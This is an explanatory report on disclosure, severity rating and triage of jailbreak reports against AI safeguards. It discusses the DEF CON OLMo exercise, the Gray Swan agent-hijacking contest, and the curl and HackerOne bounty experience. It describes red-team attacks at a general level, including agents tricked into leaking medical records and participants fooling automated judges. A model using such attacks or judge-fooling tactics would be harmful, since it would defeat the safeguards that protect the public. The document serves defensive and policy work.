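Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse. The first concerns skill in cyberattacks, and the second concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could produce work that impresses a professional hacker but take a prompting expert a week to operate, so it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to identify those three.

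The assessor adds the four marks, and the total falls into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one, so a developer shouldn't average the levels or treat four low findings as equal to one critical finding. Anthropic's example of CJS-4 is a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and its example of CJS-0 is a simple database attack from common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

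Two rules modify the sum. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum, and an assessor may use judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

- the jailbreak produces something severe in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software;
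- no fix is likely soon;
- the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other unfixed findings.

The raise-only rule stops a developer from calculating a high score and then finding reasons to lower it. But it also gives the developer more reason to set the initial marks low, especially the first, because a zero there ends the process. Anthropic's draft does not make clear whether an assessor could still raise a jailbreak's score after such a zero.

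On the discoverability axis, a technique scores zero if a trusted finder keeps it secret and the maximum if the same person publishes it. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to act, because publication makes an attack more likely, but a bounty that paid finders by this score would reward publication over discretion. A bounty that used the scale could base its payments on the first two axes alone.

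Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe class, which includes a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

### How Log4Shell drops to zero

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with an example in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in a logging component that a huge number of programs used.

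Suppose first that this happens in December 2021, before any other tool or model can find the flaw. The jailbreak gives an attacker something unavailable elsewhere, so the capability gain is high and the assessor goes on to the other three axes. Even if the total is low, the assessor could still raise the level, because one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so is a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. That reason applies even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.

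Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer. The vulnerability is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else improved in between.

A severity rating needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. Without them, a later reader can't tell whether a low rating meant the output was harmless or only that it was easy to get elsewhere. Developers should be careful about reusing old ratings, because a bypass that gets today's model to find only well-known vulnerabilities may get next year's model to find new ones.

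The moving baseline also lets weak safeguards at one company lower the severity of bypasses at another. If three developers release models that help with a certain attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a fourth model adds nothing and scores zero. Each of the four developers could point to the other three to argue that a bypass of its own model adds nothing. Safeguards are uneven enough for this to matter. Attacks that reliably broke two of four leading models failed on the other two, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the testing organisation FAR.AI. Comparison with other models is still the right way to measure what one bypass adds, but it can't show whether the industry as a whole is giving attackers too much help, so someone has to track that separately.

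### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would provide no capability gain and would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. Its simple wording would score high on discoverability, but the assessor would stop before scoring that axis. Anthropic and the government therefore disagree about capability gain, which is scored first and has the least complete evidence.

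Anthropic published lists of the cyber activities that Fable 5 should and shouldn't help with, and the outputs in the Amazon report fall into different groups. Fixing simple or already known vulnerabilities is benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is "low-risk dual use", which Fable 5 often blocks to be safe. Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which it is supposed to block. Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work fits the patches much better than it fits the exploit demonstration. The demonstration was a safeguard failure by Anthropic's own standard, though it may have given attackers nothing new.

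A developer should record whether the safeguard failed separately from how much harm the failure could do, because a real bypass can be minor, and a developer that doesn't count minor bypasses as bypasses will lose useful test cases. Anthropic drafted the scale after the controversy and had an obvious interest in one that would rate its own case as minor. The central idea is still sound, and it extends the comparison with public information that OpenAI and Google have used in their scope rules.

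### A version for the whole industry

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyberattacks and closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities, and notes that Anthropic may have helped write it, though nobody has confirmed this. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Business Standard's *Explained* says the framework aims to provide a common method for measuring severity, which would help developers see which weaknesses need attention.

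The forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. Each is scored from zero to three, and some of the scores are defined more firmly than in Anthropic's draft. A jailbreak scores three for scope only if it works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. It scores three for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards, which a developer can measure by running the same tasks on the jailbroken model and a version without safeguards.

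The forum also addresses a weakness of adding up the scores. Suppose jailbreak A barely improves on existing tools (1) but is broad (3), easy to use (3) and public (3). Jailbreak B restores the model's full abilities (3) but works on one target (0) and is hard to use (1) and to find (1). A totals ten points and B five, although B may let an attacker do something that was impossible before. Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor could raise B's rating but could not lower A's. In the forum's version, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, according to Tom's Hardware, so it limits how far popularity alone can raise a rating.

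The forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary measures, such as the platform's usage policies, should deal with it. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic may score zero because criminals already sell that service, even though the attack harms the website's owner.

### Who should do the grading?

Currently, the company whose safeguard failed is usually the one that rates the severity of the bypass. Anthropic has published its cyber severity scale, but Anthropic and OpenAI both grade biological jailbreaks against rubrics that outsiders can't see.

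Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages developers to understate severity. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. They may also fear lawsuits, because a high severity rating is a record of a model's risks, and legal scholars warned in 2024 that such records could help plaintiffs prove negligence. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release. He has found that even these developers dispute how severe a finding is, though they do listen. Ratings also differ between companies, so one developer may hardly react to a jailbreak that another treats as top severity.

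These are arguments about incentives, and neither author shows that a particular company has rated a particular report too low. Secrecy makes that almost impossible to show. Finders also have an interest in the rating, because a higher one may bring them more money or attention.

Developers have good reasons for keeping some of the material private, because publishing correct answers to biological questions is dangerous and a public rubric is easier to game. 0DIN's bounty for jailbreaks is more open, as its *Jailbreak Evaluation* shows. 0DIN publishes its method for scoring severity from 0 to 10 and accepts an answer for submission if it scores at least 70% on the relevant test. Registered researchers can check their own results before submitting. But at least one of the tests detects expected kinds of content, so an answer could cover all the expected topics, get the details wrong and still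 pass. Someone with expertise would need to check it.

These reasons justify hiding the reference answers, but not the axes, the levels or the explanation for a decision. Anthropic's cyber draft explains what separates a minor jailbreak from a critical one without publishing a working attack. A biological programme could do the same with harmless or outdated examples and keep its questions and correct answers private.

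A published rubric doesn't help a finder who thinks the developer misapplied it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to count the case in published totals, so the public could see if it often rated reports too low. In biology cases, the expert would need access to dangerous material, which limits who could serve, but few reports are likely to reach an appeal.

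It also matters who chooses the expert. In the Fable 5 case, one side chose Moussouris. Kahn cites an unnamed source who told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have made relations worse. Her technical assessment doesn't depend on her politics, but a company and a government are more likely to accept a reviewer they agreed on before the dispute began.

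CNAS would have the government judge severity. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes. Three of these roughly match Anthropic's: how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the output is and how widely people could obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. It is a useful addition because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do far more than a chatbot that gives one bad answer.

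Government testers have no product to defend, but the officials who act on their ratings may have other motives. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports closer regulation of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised questions about whether security concerns were driving the Fable 5 decision. He wants Congress to set clear rules for testing and approving models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave instead propose that an independent clearinghouse grade reports against a standard that all the leading developers helped write. Outside specialists would check the most serious cases.

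Without waiting for any of these bodies, developers could have two assessors mark each serious report, the second without seeing the first's marks, and publish how often they agree. Anthropic's draft doesn't report such a test, so outsiders don't know whether two people using its scale would give the same jailbreak the same level. If assessors often disagreed on capability gain, the developer would know that it needed clearer definitions or a better set of comparison tools, and finders would know how much to trust a single rating.

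## How much triage work does a programme create, and how can it be kept manageable?

Having two people assess each serious report adds to the significant overhead that the NCSC and AISI already expected from handling reports. The workload depends on how many reports arrive and how far each one progresses. An assessor can reject a complaint about a rude answer in minutes, but a working bypass of a biological safeguard may occupy an engineer, a specialist and a repair team for days.

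### From receipt to reply

Triage is most efficient when the cheap checks come first, so that only reports that pass them reach the people whose time is scarcest.

| Step | Question to answer | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Is the report complete, and does it need special handling? | A coordinator who knows the rules on dangerous and illegal material |
| Scope check | Do the rules cover this product, version and harm? | Someone who knows the scope statement well |
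| Duplicate check | Does the developer already know about this weakness? | Someone who knows the earlier reports and the repairs in progress |
| Reproduction | Does the bypass work about as often as the finder claims? | An engineer who can run repeated tests on the right version |
| Expert judgement | Would the answer really help someone do harm? | A specialist in that harm |
| Severity | How urgent is the problem? | The specialist, with someone who knows how attackers work |
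| Repair | What change would stop this bypass and its variants? | The team that owns the safeguard |
| Retest | Does the bypass still work, and does the safeguard now block more harmless requests? | A tester who didn't make the repair |
| Reply | What did the developer decide, and why? | Someone who can explain a technical decision to an outsider |

The coordinator should acknowledge a report when it arrives. For its security bounty, Anthropic promises to do this within three business days.

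A bypass that works only some of the time is slow to reproduce. If it works one time in five, an assessor needs 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If each attempt covers five questions, someone has to mark 70 answers.

Few people can grade those answers when the subject is dangerous biology, because it takes laboratory experience in the right field to notice that a missing step makes a protocol useless. The developer can't check by trying the protocol. It also has to trust the reviewer with the material, so it can't send the answers to just any available biologist. It could avoid the need for specialist review by counting every detailed answer as a safeguard failure, whether or not the answer is accurate, but it would then pay bounties for bypasses that produce inaccurate answers.

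### The DEF CON exercise of August 2024

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) is one of the fullest public accounts of triage for a language model. It describes an exercise at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had $10,000 for bounties and paid out $7,400.

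The model's documentation set the bounty's scope. A model card states what a model is for and how well it performs, and CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* compares it to a nutrition label. The organisers deliberately wrote a card that no model could satisfy. They wrote that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that a separate filter, WildGuard, blocked harmful ones. To earn a bounty, a finder had to show that the system didn't match the card. The judging rubric covered whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation.

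The AI Village, which hosted the exercise, asked finders to prepare their reports with Inspect, AISI's free software for building and running evaluations, according to its *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. Inspect stores a test's inputs, results and settings in a standard format, so the judges could read every report in the same way. But most participants didn't package their own data. They used a simple web interface from the security company Dreadnode, which the organisers had intended as a warm-up, and most of the reports the judges accepted came through it. Bugcrowd, which hosts bounties, provided the software for messages between finders and judges.

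A vendor panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the company receiving the reports. Its members worked in language models, AI safety, computer security and law. McGregor and colleagues liken each decision to a small peer review, because each report was an argument that the evidence contradicted the card. With 200 reports to assess, the panel examined a report in full only after it had passed quicker checks. Spending even 20 minutes on a first look at each report would have taken about 67 hours, or slightly more than four people working two eight-hour days.

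The panel rejected most submissions at the first stage because the flaw was not significant enough. The most common reason was that the finder had shown one example of a known kind of failure, with no evidence that it happened systematically. The panel wrote standard replies for these cases and replied individually only to reports that got further.

Many participants came from computer security, where a single working example is enough, and the panel's demand for evidence of a systematic failure frustrated them. During the first day, the panel added a $50 bounty for an interesting single prompt and kept the $500 bounty for systematic failures. This encouraged people to continue, but they could mass-produce jailbreaks, and the panel soon had large numbers of $50 claims. At the end of the day, it stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the security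 engineer, had earned some of the $50 awards and was frustrated by the change, but he continued and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 altogether.

McGregor and colleagues don't give the number of accepted reports, but the payments put an upper limit on it if $50 was the smallest award. The security engineer's remaining $350 would cover seven $50 awards, bringing the engineer's total to nine paid reports. The other participants shared $5,050, enough for at most 101 such awards. So no more than 110 of the 200 reports earned money, and the real number was probably much lower because some of the money went on larger awards.

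The organisers planned the event in three months and had to join four separate pieces of software. The system logged every prompt and answer, which McGregor and colleagues found especially valuable because finders couldn't report only the failures. Even so, when the panel checked samples of the data, it found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. McGregor and colleagues most wanted a way for finders to label each answer themselves, for example as safe or unsafe. The automatic scoring tools they had provided were "more confusing than useful".

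Staffing mattered more than software. The panel in effect ran a help desk, and volunteers acted as go-betweens, helping participants improve their reports. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the event would have failed without this personal contact, which would be hard to reproduce in an online programme with finders in many time zones. McGregor and colleagues suggest better instructions, a report template and public examples of good reports, which would answer many of the same questions in advance.

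While reading reports, the panel also discovered that its target was not set up as expected. It had expected a guaranteed refusal whenever WildGuard detected a harmful request, but the system only prompted OLMo to answer again with an instruction to refuse. This setup made jailbreaks easier, and many reports reflected it directly or indirectly. An hour spent checking the configuration beforehand might have saved much of the work of triaging those reports.

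The exercise also showed how much expertise it takes to judge reports about even an ordinary model. A participating policy researcher showed that OLMo gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The model card could be read as supporting that use, so the panel, which had legal experts to consult, changed the card to rule it out. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can't judge flaws in a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. That is sensible for legal advice, but it doesn't help with biological bypasses, because the developer has already prohibited the dangerous answers and still needs a biologist to tell whether the model has given one.

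### Judging 1.8 million attempts

A contest can produce far more material than a panel of people could read. In the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, participants attacked AI agents powered by 22 models in 44 tasks, such as getting an agent to reveal another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan, AISI and several other institutions, reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of them successful. Human judges would have needed about 30,000 hours to review every attempt at one minute each, or about 5,200 hours to review only the successes at five minutes each.

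The organisers therefore let software make the first decision. For some tasks, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, such as changing another user's record. For others, three language models read the whole conversation and the success criteria, and the majority decided. Some tasks used both methods. A participant who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model a limited number of times each day, and then ask AISI for a human decision. According to Gray Swan (2025), AISI also helped calibrate the automated judges. The paper doesn't report the number of appeals, so readers can't use it to calculate how many hours of human judging a contest this large requires.

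The automated judges made mistakes in the participants' favour. One task was to make an agent write in French, which its instructions prohibited. A participant got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the judge accepted this as French text. Another task was to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A participant told it that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, which made the higher price look fair. The judge should have rejected this attempt because the agent didn't know it was overcharging.

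The researchers found these cases by reading only some of the submissions, and they don't estimate how many of the 62,000 successes were wrong. When they later selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark, they first filtered the submissions with a stricter judge, told to give a low score if in doubt. A developer therefore shouldn't treat the 62,000 attempts that passed the initial quick test as confirmed reports.

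Automated judging lets organisers run contests often. CAISI describes a later Gray Swan competition in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's contest on hijacking agents between late 2025 and August 2026, followed by a three-week public bounty that several developers sponsored.

### What happened to software bounties

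Software projects have better records of how many reports they receive and how many are worthless. The most detailed come from curl, a free program for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations. Curl started its bounty with HackerOne in 2019, and for several years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability.

By July 2025 that share had fallen to about 5%. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) classed about 20% of the year's reports as AI slop, meaning plausible but worthless text from a language model. He suspected that AI had misled the writers of many others. The project was receiving about two reports a week, but eight had arrived in the previous week. Three or four of its seven security volunteers worked on each report, usually for 30 minutes to three hours each.

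By those figures, each report takes between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. When one report in 20 is real, the team spends between 30 and 240 hours for each vulnerability it confirms. At the earlier rate of 15%, it would spend between 10 and 80 hours. Some of the volunteers had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all their time for the week.

Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he explained that he wanted to remove the incentive to submit invented faults. But according to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had little or no increase in reports over the same year. Payment alone therefore doesn't explain why curl was affected so badly, and Stenberg said he didn't know the reason.

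Later events make payment look even less important. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg writes that by April 2026 the number of reports had doubled again, even though curl no longer paid for them. Nearly all showed signs of AI assistance, but they were now good, and the share that proved real had returned to about 15% or 16%. In late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026). The reports were longer and more detailed than before, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever.

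Better reports had replaced one kind of work with another. A project that received two reports a week, 5% of them real, would have about one vulnerability to repair every ten weeks. With seven a week and 15% real, it would have about one every week. Many of the other reports described real faults that weren't security problems. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* estimates that about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports in 2026 were "just a bug". Such reports take longer to dismiss than invented ones because the fault exists. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* announced that the curl release scheduled for 14 October 2026 would fix 22 vulnerabilities.

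Other programmes had trouble in 2026 too:

- Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments because of invalid AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.
- The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source projects, stopped accepting submissions at the end of March. HackerOne said that AI had changed the balance between finding faults and repairing them, as Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports. Node.js lost its rewards as a result.
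- Google stopped accepting AI-generated reports in its open-source bounty because many contained invented explanations or described faults with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026).

These cases come from projects that had a problem worth announcing, so they don't show what happens in a typical bounty programme. They still give AI developers good reason to plan for sudden changes in the number and quality of reports.

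Some lessons from software bug bounties don't transfer well to AI safeguards. A false claim about a fault in curl may take hours to disprove because someone has to study the code. A false claim that a prompt works takes much less work to check, since a program can send the prompt 30 times and record the answers. The false claims that take the most work are about harm, when the bypass works but the answer is less dangerous than it looks. A language model can write a convincing explanation of why a worthless protocol is dangerous, and it takes a specialist to recognise the error. Such reports would resemble curl's reports of real but harmless bugs more than its slop reports.

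Fixing reported flaws may be easier to scale for AI safeguards than for software such as curl. Each vulnerability in curl can need its own code change, whereas a developer can retrain a classifier once on many reported prompts. Biological programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are also open only to accepted applicants, which should protect them from the mass submissions that an open channel can receive.

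### A staffing calculation

Suppose a developer receives 300 reports a month. The first check takes 20 minutes per report and covers receipt, scope and duplicates. After this check, 45 reports are left to reproduce, at three hours each, and 15 of those go to a specialist for six hours each. These inputs are invented, and a developer should replace them with its own. For the second pair of columns, suppose also that repairs before launch cut the number of reports at every stage by 40%.

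| Stage | Reports | Hours | Reports after earlier fixes | Hours after earlier fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check, 20 minutes each | 300 | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| Reproduction, 3 hours each | 45 | 135 | 27 | 81 |
| Specialist, 6 hours each | 15 | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Total | | 325 | | 195 |

If each staff member has 120 hours a month for triage, the developer needs the equivalent of 2.7 people without the earlier fixes and 1.6 with them. Neither total includes repairs, retests or disputes with finders.

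The saving depends heavily on which reports disappear, and the even reduction is a simplifying assumption. If the fixes removed 120 reports that would have failed the first check anyway, they would save only 40 hours. If they instead removed just 18 of the reports that would have reached reproduction, including six that would have gone to the specialist, they would save 96 hours: six of first checks, 54 of reproduction and 36 of specialist time. The fixes worth making first are therefore for known bypasses that work and produce dangerous-looking answers, because every report of such a bypass goes through the time-consuming stages.

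The total also doesn't show whether one person is a bottleneck. If the only specialist can spare 60 hours a month, she can judge ten reports in that time, and her backlog grows by five every month. After six months, 30 reports are waiting, which is three months of her work. Hiring another engineer would not help, since the engineer can't judge the answers. The developer would have to find a second specialist, send the first one fewer reports or accept that some serious findings will wait for months.

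A flood of AI-written reports could affect the two kinds of staff differently, depending on the reports' quality. If 300 extra reports arrived and all failed the first check, the total would rise by 100 hours to 425, but the specialist's hours wouldn't change. If the extra reports were as good as the original ones, every figure would double, bringing the total to 650 hours and the specialist's time to 180. Curl's recent experience makes the second case worth planning for.

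### Which remedies help, and what might they reject?

*Entry screening* reduces triage work most when bad reports come from repeat senders. McGregor and colleagues recommend reputation scores, which Bugcrowd uses to filter submissions for its commercial clients. HackerOne also lowers a finder's score after a bad report, but Stenberg found this useless against newcomers, who could open another account the following week. A score works better as a condition of entry, because a new account starts without one. But that would also exclude a biologist who has never entered a bounty, even though she may be well placed to recognise a dangerous answer. A programme could let newcomers send one report at a time until one proves valid.

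Asking finders whether they used AI is a poor way to screen reports. Curl added this question to its form, and according to LWN it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Honest answers wouldn't help much now either, since nearly all of curl's good reports also involve AI. Stenberg rejected suggestions that curl charge a submission fee because international payments are troublesome and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

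*Required proof* moves work from the assessor to the finder. Anthropic requires finders in its security bounty to validate every vulnerability and include a working demonstration, and may close false reports from AI or automated scanners as "Not Applicable". This rule applies to false reports, so it doesn't penalise finders who use AI and check the results. Nextcloud asks for screenshots as proof of manual checking. These are weaker proof than a working demonstration because they are easy to fake and the assessor can't easily rerun the test from them.

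For a safeguard bypass, the best proof is a script that the developer can run automatically before anyone reads the report. In the staffing example, cutting reproduction from three hours to one would save 90 hours a month, as much as the specialist's whole workload. Requiring a script would disadvantage people who can't write one, including an ordinary user who stumbles on a serious bypass. The paid programme can require proof if the developer also has an unpaid channel that accepts reports without it.

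Requiring one issue per report makes each report easier to assign, track and close. Anthropic allows an exception when a finder has to combine several vulnerabilities to show their effect. A safeguard programme needs the same exception, since the parts of such a chain could each look harmless if reported separately. It also needs to define what counts as one issue. A universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer ten questions is one issue, and the ten answers are evidence of it. Without a clear rule, a finder might send ten reports and expect ten payments.

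*First reproducible report wins* limits what the developer pays for duplicates, but it saves little reading time because someone still has to compare the second report with the first. The rule also encourages people to send reports before testing them properly, although requiring that staff can reproduce the result reduces this temptation. It is harsh on finders of unreliable bypasses. If a bypass happens to fail when the assessor tests the first report but works when a later one is tested, the later finder could take the reward. The rule may also lead staff to dismiss a later report that contains a more dangerous version of the same method. A developer can prevent this by testing the later version before closing the report, and paying extra if it reveals a wider problem.

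Automated grading worked tolerably in the Gray Swan contest and badly at DEF CON, most likely because Gray Swan's organisers had written success criteria for each of 44 tasks, while DEF CON's finders chose which flaws to report. Automated grading therefore suits a programme with a fixed question set much better than one that accepts reports of any flaw.

Even an accurate grader produces many false alarms when successes are rare. Suppose 34 of every 1,000 attempts truly succeed, about the share that the judges accepted in the Gray Swan contest. A grader that recognises 95% of successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures would pass about 32 real successes and 19 false ones, so about 37% of the results it passed would be wrong. A person would still have to check those 51 results, but wouldn't have to read the other 949.

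The grader would also miss about two real successes in every 1,000 attempts. Gray Swan's appeals let participants challenge such mistakes, and the daily limit stopped them from appealing every rejection. Developers should also have people read a random sample of rejected attempts, because a finder who trusts the grader may never appeal. In a biological programme, the grader could reject obviously vague or harmless answers and leave the specialist to check the detailed ones for accuracy.

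The curl project's latest remedy is to make minor reports public. According to Stenberg, from 26 October 2026 the project wants people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in its public tracker, and will keep only the more serious ones private. Finders can then see what others have reported, which should reduce duplicates. An AI developer could do the same for harmless failures. It would be a bad policy for bypasses whose severity is still in doubt, since anyone could use the prompt while the developer was assessing its severity.

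Triage takes less time when each report goes straight to the right team, whether safety or security. Google says in its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* that it moved AI reports from a general abuse programme to a dedicated one with clearer rules on scope and rewards. Anthropic has a separate address for jailbreak reports, which keeps them away from staff who expect faults in code.

Separate channels work badly for findings that belong to both teams. A hijacked browsing agent may involve a weak safeguard and an ordinary software fault, and each team could reasonably close the report as out of scope. The attack on ChatGPT Agent that CAISI reported combined both kinds of flaw. A developer can avoid losing such reports by giving both teams the same queue, or by making whichever team receives a report responsible for it until the other team accepts it.

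## Who may take part, and what may they publish?

A developer that can't handle more reports can limit who sends them. Companies that restrict who may take part usually also restrict what participants may say afterwards, but these are separate decisions.

### Open to all, by application or by invitation

In an open programme, anyone can read the rules and send a report. Everyone can see that an application programme exists, but only accepted applicants get the details. Outsiders can't see an invitation-only programme at all, because the developer picks testers by their known skills. In *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, Parsons (2026) describes these forms for Intigriti, a company that hosts bounties. He adds that a platform can open a programme to all registered users whose identity it has checked.

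| | Open to all | By application | By invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Most, including people who find a bypass by accident | Fewer, since they must qualify and accept the terms | Fewest, since the developer must already know of them |
| Risk of leaks | Finders have promised little, but hold none of the developer's secrets | Every accepted tester may hold secret questions | The same, with fewer people holding them |
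| Triage load | Highest and hardest to predict | Limited by the number accepted | Lowest, and the developer can add testers gradually |
| Example | Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | The biological programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic's model safety bounty before August 2024 |

Restricting entry protects the developer's secrets better than it contains bypasses. If each tester independently had a 1% chance of leaking the secret biological questions, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 testers and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, and careful vetting should lower it, but the risk still grows with the number of testers.

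People can, however, discover a bypass without joining a programme. Someone who finds one and then has their application rejected still has the bypass and has signed no agreement. Anthropic acknowledged this risk in its 2025 safeguards report, which describes paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

The NCSC and AISI suggested a hybrid in which anyone may take part but trusted testers get extra access, and Parsons quotes this with approval. It seems better than any of the three forms alone, since the developer can keep its questions within a small group and still hear from everyone else. However, the open part still needs as much triage. Parsons thinks a private programme may attract enough of the few people with the right skills, but points out that many researchers learn those skills in public programmes. He suggests using a public programme with a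 narrow scope to find people worth inviting to a private one.

### What participants must keep secret

Everyone who joins Anthropic's biological programme must sign a confidentiality agreement. Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not disclose:

- any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed;
- the test questions;
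- details of the models, classifiers and other safeguards;
- who else takes part;
- anything else about the programme.

Secrecy about the questions and the other participants is easy to justify, but it is harder to see why a finder should never discuss a jailbreak that no longer works. The published rules give no end date for this duty of secrecy. They also let Anthropic use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and "without further obligation", so Anthropic may publish a jailbreak that its finder must keep secret.

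One of the programme's aims is to collect jailbreaks that are already public. A participant who reports one might have to keep it confidential, even though anyone can read it. Confidentiality agreements often exempt public information, but Anthropic doesn't mention an exemption in its published rules.

OpenAI's wording, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, is shorter and at least as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA [non-disclosure agreement]". They read both companies' terms as forbidding outside disclosure indefinitely unless the company consents.

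HackerOne hosts Anthropic's programme, but its general rules on publication give these participants little help. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a programme on the default setting publishes a resolved report within 30 days if neither side objects. Other programmes require the company's agreement, though the finder may publish without it if the company ignores a formal request for 180 days, despite a reminder at least every 30 days. A programme's own policy can rule this out. Private programmes are confidential by default, and HackerOne advises anyone who intends to publish not to join one.

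### Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic announced a different kind of programme on 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5. Security researchers can use it to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of that model through HackerOne. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock.

Neither this announcement nor Anthropic's longer post in July sets out the channel's terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give the fullest account. They report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, but that Anthropic pays nothing. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

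These terms closely resemble those Anthropic already had for ordinary software faults. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, the company supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to restrict reports about similar faults in other companies' services. Anthropic's security bounty has the same provisions.

The right to publish is limited under both policies because finders must hear from Anthropic in writing before telling the public, and neither policy sets a deadline for that reply. Anthropic could therefore delay publication indefinitely by never replying. If the cyber channel has the same rule, its finders also depend on Anthropic to reply, though they have at least not agreed to permanent silence.

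Anthropic sets disclosure deadlines for vulnerabilities that its AI tools find in other people's software. From 2027, it will allow 30 days before disclosing a serious one, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Zorz explains that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally doesn't apply to reports that outsiders send to the company. Thirty days might be too short to fix a bypass that requires a new classifier design, but the argument about rediscovery also applies to jailbreaks, because many people probe the same models.

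Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic opened the cyber channel because of outside pressure over Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous than biological ones. The timing supports this view. A more principled reason for treating the two differently is that defenders can often use the code that a cyber jailbreak produces, while a biological jailbreak has fewer legitimate uses. That would justify keeping biological prompts secret for longer, but not permanently barring a participant from saying that she found a jailbreak and that Anthropic fixed it.

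### Safe harbour for jailbreak testing

Asking a model for dangerous answers usually breaks its developer's usage policy. A tester who does this without permission could lose their account and might face legal action. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, warn that broad readings of terms of service, such as bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", can also deter researchers. A script that sends one prompt 100 times could well count as automatic data collection.

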